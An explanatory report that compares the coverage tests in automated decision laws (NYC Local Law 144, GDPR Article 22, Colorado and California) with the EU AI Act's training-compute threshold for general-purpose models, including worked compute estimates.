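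- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer that shows no sign of complying may have a lawful reason or an unlawful one, and an outsider can't tell which. For example, it may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. The researchers call this condition "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied but not those that had failed to comply, because nobody outside the companies knew how many were covered.

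Many employers seem to have decided that the law didn't cover them. In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 that answered said so. Their answers weren't checked, so they may all have been right. One other company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That removes the risk of a biased tool for those applicants, but people may not screen them any more fairly. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its tool.

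Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation would reach $547,500 in a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might help the plaintiff win. An employer that fears a lawsuit can avoid creating this evidence by concluding that its software never outweighs its recruiters' judgment.

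The researchers would remove that choice by covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Data & Society had argued for much the same change during the rulemaking, so the study's recommendation isn't independent of that campaign. The study's count of missing audits also doesn't show that the narrow definition is why they are missing, since some employers may use no such tool or may not know about the law. A stronger reason for the change is that a regulator can check whether software produces a score, but can't easily check how much a recruiter relied on it.

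### Enforcement before and after 2026

The department relied largely on complaints, which were hard for job seekers to make. It asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. But applicants normally learn from the notice that an employer uses a tool, so someone who never received a notice would have trouble naming it.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the City Council that the department hadn't received a significant number of complaints. She also said that her staff weren't experts in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given them no new resources for this law, and that they took an "education-first approach".

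In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

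The 17 cases are only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide violation rate. DLA Piper describes the department's checks as reviews of audits that companies had posted. Such reviews can find omissions in an audit, but they can't identify employers that wrongly decided they didn't need one. According to the Comptroller, the department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. Timko and Schmidt also list limited proactive enforcement among the main shortcomings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

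The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff to handle them and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations matter most when employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, because an inspector who watches recruiters use the retailer's software could see that they never reach the bottom of the list.

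The department's leadership also changed in 2026, when Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, which suggests that its lawyers expect questions about them.

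More inspectors could find employers that misdescribe how they use a tool, but they couldn't fine an employer whose use falls outside the three situations. The department wrote that test and could widen it by amending its rules, without a new law from the Council. If the department restored the words "or modify", for example, the hospital would find it much harder to explain why it needs no audit.

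## Laws that turn on how much a human decides: the GDPR, Colorado and California

New York City's test depends on how much weight an employer gives a score. Laws in the EU, Colorado and California similarly apply when software makes a decision about a person or plays a large enough part in one, and they cover loans and housing as well as jobs. A company can sometimes avoid these laws by adding an employee to the process.

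These laws depend on how much a human decides because an employee can notice the software's mistakes, hear the applicant's side and change the result. An employee who only clicks "confirm" does none of this. If that click counted as human review, the applicant would get the software's decision without the law's protection, so each law needs a way to tell real review from a formality.

### "Solely" in Article 22

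The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the law is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions when a contract with the person requires them, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

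Article 22 of the GDPR can apply whether or not a system counts as AI. For example, it can cover software that decides benefits claims using rules written by people, which the AI Act probably doesn't cover.

Under the *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), issued by Europe's data protection regulators, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone press a button. A decision still counts as "solely" automated unless a reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber, which had dismissed drivers for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

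### The SCHUFA judgment

The problem is harder when one company calculates a score and another uses it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

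The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) answered by going through three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
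- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's calculation did.
- **It must affect the person significantly.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It was worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the lender might have to but generally wouldn't have it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and the court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided one.

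Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, explains that the contested step was treating the score as a decision. The court applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, which is nearly always automatic, and considered the banks' reliance on the score only when it assessed the score's effect. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that bank staff made no difference if they followed the scores almost every time, which is right for SCHUFA. But the court didn't decide whether a bank's own refusal is solely automated when a clerk approves it. A lender that builds its own scores has the information SCHUFA withheld, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise in the same way.

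The ruling makes a credit agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. A score is a decision if banks refuse nearly everyone who falls below a certain level, but the same score may not be one if they consider it alongside savings and salary. The agency could have banks promise in their contracts not to rely strongly on its scores. If the banks didn't also change how they lend, the promise would reclassify the score without changing its use, and a court could discover this by looking at refusal rates.

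In February 2025 the court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. If the credit agency claimed trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

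In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Currently, a lender's critics can argue that automation is never "necessary" for a loan that a bank employee could assess. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR and AI Act amendments are in separate bills. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the two had "diverged sharply" after negotiators reached a deal on the AI bill.

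### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Companies could not avoid Colorado's first AI law by having a person make the final decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Even a score that counted for 5 percent of an applicant's total could qualify, because it could change the result in a close case.

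The bill would also have required companies that used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin.

Colorado's legislators had until 1 February 2026 to change the law. In a special session in August 2025 they failed to agree on changes and postponed the law to 30 June 2026. A legal challenge followed in federal court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, while Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, mentions only that the state's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce the law that summer. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 Act never took effect. The 2024 Act's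 sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. The act replaces the term "artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology", meaning any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone.

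The technology must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means that its output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The new test is somewhat narrower than the old one, which also covered outputs that could have changed the result but didn't.

Legislators cut the duties much more than the scope. Companies no longer have to assess their systems for discrimination. They must tell people beforehand that they use the technology, and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. After such a decision, the person can also correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

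### How Colorado would test a reviewer's independence

Companies can still argue that their staff made the decision and that the software's part was minimal. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions of a rule for judging this. Both presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, was seen by the decision-maker or filtered what they saw, and was consistent with the result. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, says the presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

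The versions differ in how a company can rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is minimal | Its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental | It wasn't a substantial factor, for example because other information played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence the company can offer | The reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it | The reviewer analysed substantial other information that was consistent with the result, and had the knowledge and authority to decide |

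A judgement recorded before the person sees the software's output is good evidence, because the output can't have shaped it, but Standard 2 doesn't require one. A loan officer could look at the score first, then open the file and find something that supports a refusal, which is rarely difficult. The law blog Byte Back (2026) also predicts that companies will find it easier to stay outside the law under Standard 2.

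The department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft on 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026). The attorney general must adopt final rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027.

Under either standard, the company must notify people before it knows whether the presumption will apply. A lender can't tell in advance which of the software's recommendations its officer will reject, so notifying every applicant would be safest. A general notice on a website is enough.

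Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before facing enforcement. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, the state's older privacy regulations, distinguish "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing instead of applying an all-or-nothing test. Companies must assess risky profiling in all three categories, but they can refuse a person's request to opt out only if a human was properly involved.

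### California's retreat to "replace"

California began with wording almost as broad as Colorado's. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) drafted rules for technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The last phrase covered a score that a person used as a key factor in making a decision.

The draft used examples to show that a spreadsheet could count as automated decision-making technology depending on how it was used. It would count if a manager used it to run a regression on top performers' data and then promoted junior employees who resembled them, but not if the manager used it to add up colleagues' ratings. Colorado's new law instead excludes spreadsheets if they need human analysis and use no machine learning.

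After heavy criticism, the CPPA narrowed the definition in May 2025. The final regulations cover technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of substantial replacement, which is using an output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must do three things:

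- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

This definition makes "substantially" a yes-or-no question, although the word suggests a matter of degree. If a reviewer meets the conditions, the technology is outside the rules even if she agrees with it 999 times in 1,000. Otherwise, the business must give people notice, access to information about the technology and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. According to an article in the National Law Review, businesses can avoid these burdens with sufficient human involvement.

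The CPPA also removed its references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would then call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed because the definition covers any technology that computes with personal information and replaces human decisions. A company trying to avoid the rules would have a better chance if it changed how it describes its human reviewers.

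### What businesses say about broad wording

Business groups want Colorado to move closer to California. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) says Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. The financial industry group SIFMA (2026) wants the state to recognise that software doesn't materially influence a decision when it only sorts cases for a person to review.

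The law already excludes many routine tools, including spell-checkers, tools for scheduling and fraud prevention, and software that only summarises information for a human reviewer. Software that sorts cases is harder to classify. For example, a lender's software might approve simple applications at once and send the rest to an officer. The applicants sent to the officer get a human decision, which supports SIFMA's position. But they may wait longer and face more scrutiny, and if the software selects them unfairly, the officer may never see the approved applications that would reveal the unfairness.

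Crenshaw mainly objects to the presumption, which he says confuses correlation with causation. If a trained loan officer and a model both assess applicants accurately, they will usually agree, and the lender will have to rebut the presumption almost every time. He argues that this penalises accuracy and gives lenders less reason to have people review decisions at all.

Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. But an applicant or inspector outside the company can rarely see anything else. The company holds the records that could settle the question, and the presumption makes it produce them. Having officers write down a provisional decision before they see the score would answer his objection with little extra work, though only Standard 1 lists this as evidence. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, have pressed Colorado for stronger rules.

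Crenshaw also wants to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria, such as an eligibility threshold, because they exercise no discretion. But the manager who set the threshold never looks at the applicants it rejects, and if the program has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, a person needs to notice the error.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

In some workplaces, human review is nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests.

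Polish job centres are a less extreme example. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred results. The low rate alone doesn't prove that they deferred too much, since they had no reason to change a correct result. But Panoptykon also pointed to clerks' lack of time and their fear of having to justify a change to their supervisors.

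Experiments can separate agreement from deference because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. The radiologists were trained specialists who looked at the scans themselves, so they would probably have met California's three conditions.

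Reviewers may also adopt a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the hiring, so recruiters who have to work with the new employee might take more care.

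Evidence on the other side comes from a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what happened when a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which a clerk who sees only a number cannot do.

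A fully independent reviewer can still make decisions worse by overruling software. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with employees who left sooner.

These studies give little support to a blanket exemption for decisions that a person reviews. Whether review works depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time she has and how good her judgement is, but the legal tests mostly check her authority and the steps she followed. Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and proposes that agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. A company could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong scores to the reviewer's queue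 and counting how many she catches.

### One clerk under all three laws

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week. Its software scores each one and recommends refusing 400. A clerk sees the applicant's name, the score and the recommendation, and spends an average of six seconds on each application before clicking "confirm". She has had training and may change any result, but changes only four a week.

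Suppose the lender replaces her with loan officers who spend ten minutes reading each file and nearly always reach the same result as the software.

| Law | Clerk confirms in six seconds | Officer reads the file and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covered; the review is a formality | Lender's decision probably not covered; an outside agency's score still could be |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (never in force) | Covered | Covered |
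| Colorado's 2026 law | Covered; the clerk looked at nothing but the output | Presumed covered, but the lender could rebut this, more easily under Standard 2 |
| California's regulations | Meets the definition, but much loan data is exempt | Doesn't meet the definition |

The clerk has the authority that California requires, but she doesn't review any other relevant information. California's rules may not apply to the lender anyway, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers data that California's rules exempt. A large employer in California that used the same six-second routine to reject job applicants would not have this exemption.

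In Europe, the lender could accept that Article 22 applies and argue that automated decisions are necessary for its loan contracts. It would then have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked. In Colorado, it would have to explain each refusal and offer a review where commercially reasonable. The notice that federal law already requires could serve as the explanation if it contained the right information.

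The lender might instead add a tab with the applicant's bank statements and require the clerk to open it, which would raise her time to 30 seconds. The log would then show that she had viewed other information every time. California's rules set no minimum time, so an inspector would have to argue that nobody can analyse months of bank statements that quickly. That should be easy to show at 30 seconds, but much harder at three minutes.

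Properly reviewing every file would take about 167 hours a week, the work of four full-time employees, while the clerk's checks take under two hours. If the lender accepted that the law applied and 20 refused applicants a week asked for a review, spending ten minutes on each would take a little over three hours. Even with the cost of notices and explanations, complying could well be cheaper than properly reviewing every file to stay outside the law. The exemption is therefore most attractive to lenders that can pass off a quick review as a real one.

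## The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations

The laws on automated decisions apply to particular uses of software, but a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single use when its developer releases it. EU legislators therefore used the amount of computation that goes into training to identify the models that could do the most damage. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk that could significantly affect the EU market or society as a whole.

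Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

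### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total number of operations before they start pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. A developer that plans to use 2 × 10^25 operations therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists. One that plans to use 8 × 10^24 doesn't, but it has to keep counting because any later training it gives the same model adds to the total.

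Regulators can learn little about a model's risks before it is trained. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, therefore recommends several notifications. The company would send the first when it decides how much computing power to allocate, typically three or four weeks before training, and fuller ones once training is complete and the model is final.

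The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a standard that rises as those models improve, even if the threshold stays the same. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 is over the threshold but may be well behind the best models. Its provider can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that it isn't among the most advanced.

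The provider bears the burden of proof and has to comply while the Commission considers its argument. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because the provider still has to keep checking that they work. A provider that gets an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Act describes successful rebuttals as exceptional, but as the training compute of the best models rises further above 10^25, more providers will have a good argument, and officials will have to assess each case.

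The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. To change the threshold itself, it has to adopt a delegated act, which it writes alone but which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51(3) requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, which leaves the timing largely to the Commission. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Heim (2024) points out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that the second example is misplaced, because better chips make 10^25 operations cheaper but don't change what a model trained with that many operations can do.

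### The lower threshold for general-purpose models

The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so the Commission also had to explain which models those are. The Act defines them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The Commission decided it couldn't list all the relevant abilities, so it used training compute again. It treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

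The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that several of its reference models were research projects that the Act wasn't meant to cover. It also allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 operations to train, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it took fewer than 10^23.

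The Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, 10^23 training operations, is a proxy for parameter count, which is itself a proxy for generality. One of the Act's recitals treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission's own examples show that parameter count and compute correspond only loosely. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below the indicator. Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23, which is above it, because its developer used about eleven times as many training tokens.

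### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, developers should count all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples of what to include and exclude.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
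| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Training a "teacher" model used for distillation |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model, often to a narrower task. Synthetic data is training material generated by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

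Because of the exclusion for public data, a developer just above the threshold could publish its synthetic data and argue that it no longer has to count the operations used to generate it. Its model would be the same, though competitors could train on the data too. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may not be able to tell synthetic data apart from other data online, but that reason doesn't apply to a developer that generated the data itself.

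### Estimating compute for two models from 2024

Developers can choose any method of estimation that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. For most language models there is a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to compute the model's prediction. It takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

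Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula should use 37 billion.

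| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compared with the threshold | 3.8 times as much | A third as much |

Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was far above the threshold.

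DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison, although only the Llama model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The result deserves some caution because DeepSeek was testing its own product, but it suggests that a model below the threshold can compete with one that took more than ten times as much computation to train.

The other common method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours. If the peak is 989 trillion operations a second and the chips achieved 40 percent of it, the total is 4.0 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth higher than the formula's result. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a less precise number format, for which the peak is twice as high. With that peak and the same 40 percent, the total is 7.9 × 10^24.

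All three estimates are below the threshold, so the choice of method doesn't matter here, but it could for a model closer to 10^25. With a 30 percent margin of error, if a developer reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, the actual number could be above or below the threshold.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies adapt a model that another company developed. The European Commission didn't want every one of them to take on a provider's duties, so it suggests that a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model does too.

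A third of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. When a modifier retrains all the parameters, each token takes as much computation as in the original training, so the rule's limit is equivalent to 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

| Modification of Llama 3.1 405B | Operations | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital trains it on 1 billion tokens of medical text | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.006% | No |
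| A software company trains it on 3 trillion tokens of code | 7.3 × 10^24 | 19% | No |
| A rival developer trains it on 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes, with systemic risk |

The software company uses more than twice the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3 and still takes on none of a provider's duties. It would become a provider if Meta had kept its figures secret and the company had no way to estimate them. The Commission would then use the 10^25 threshold in place of the original model's compute, which would lower the company's limit almost fourfold, to 3.3 × 10^24.

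The Commission chose a relative test because giving a large model a set amount of new data takes more computation than giving it to a small one. The test makes sense as a measure of how much new training a model has had, but it works less well as a measure of new danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and someone who wants a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may need far less data than the hospital. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third test at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

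The rule could also let a model cross the 10^25 threshold without anyone becoming responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company's addition is only 31 percent of the original compute, so it doesn't count as a provider under the one-third indicator. The first company isn't responsible for training that someone else did. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that the modification was significant. It could also designate the modified model.

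### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the most suitable metric currently available for finding models that need scrutiny. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, when a regulator can still ask them to protect the model better against theft. Cloud companies could check much of this compute use from their own records without seeing the model.

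A compute threshold also mostly spares small companies, because training above it is expensive. Heim's 2024 article assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At that price, 10^25 operations would cost about $13 million if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. That figure excludes staff and earlier experiments. It will fall as chips improve, so the threshold will gradually apply to developers with less money.

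The main argument for the threshold is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its developer increases compute along with data and parameters. Practical abilities are less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved quickly. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test may give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, compute predicts a model's general quality better than it predicts when the model can help someone make a weapon.

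Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the threshold to be a filter that leads to closer examination, and Heim agrees. Heim co-wrote both *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and the study for the Commission's research centre, so the main defences of compute thresholds aren't independent of each other.

Heim also argues that the threshold is hard to get around, because cutting training compute generally makes a model worse, whereas a developer could make a model do badly on one benchmark without making it much less capable. This is persuasive for a company that wants to use 10^26 operations, because it would have to give up more than 90 percent of them. But a company that plans to use 1.05 × 10^25 could avoid a large increase in duties by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, about 6 percent less, and its customers probably wouldn't notice.

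A company could also misreport its total. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU relies on figures from developers and has no independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report estimates from both methods, that regulators investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, and that whistleblowers have protected channels. They concede that the Act may not give regulators the power to obtain cloud companies' records.

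### The case against compute as a proxy

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab and wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on her paper and questions both assumptions behind the EU's threshold, that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

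Cohere disputes the first assumption by listing other things that improve a model, including cleaner data, fine-tuning, access to tools and better designs. It also cites small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

Parameters aren't the same as compute, so this comparison needs checking. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The weaker model used about five times as much compute, which supports Cohere's argument, but it also came out seven months earlier. The example shows that compute is a poor way to compare models from different dates or developers. It doesn't refute Heim's claim that a given developer, with the methods it has at the time, gets a better model by using more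 compute.

The second assumption is weaker. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, which good evidence links to harm. The danger from an AI model also depends on its training data, its safeguards, and who uses it for what. Heim accepts that many harms call for rules about use, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The compute threshold is meant for models whose possible uses nobody can list in advance, but regulators still need a way to tell which of those models' capabilities are dangerous.

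Cohere also warned in July 2024 that probably no existing model met the thresholds then in law, so they would miss current risks. This objection held up less well, because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that same month, trained with nearly four times the EU's threshold. Cohere develops language models and so had an interest in lighter regulation, though this doesn't make its technical points wrong.

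The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that the thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't depend on how a product works. The Act's definition of an AI system comes closer to that principle, but it leaves lenders unsure whether a logistic regression counts. The threshold is easier to apply, because a developer with reasonable records can find out whether training its model took more than 10^25 operations.

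### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

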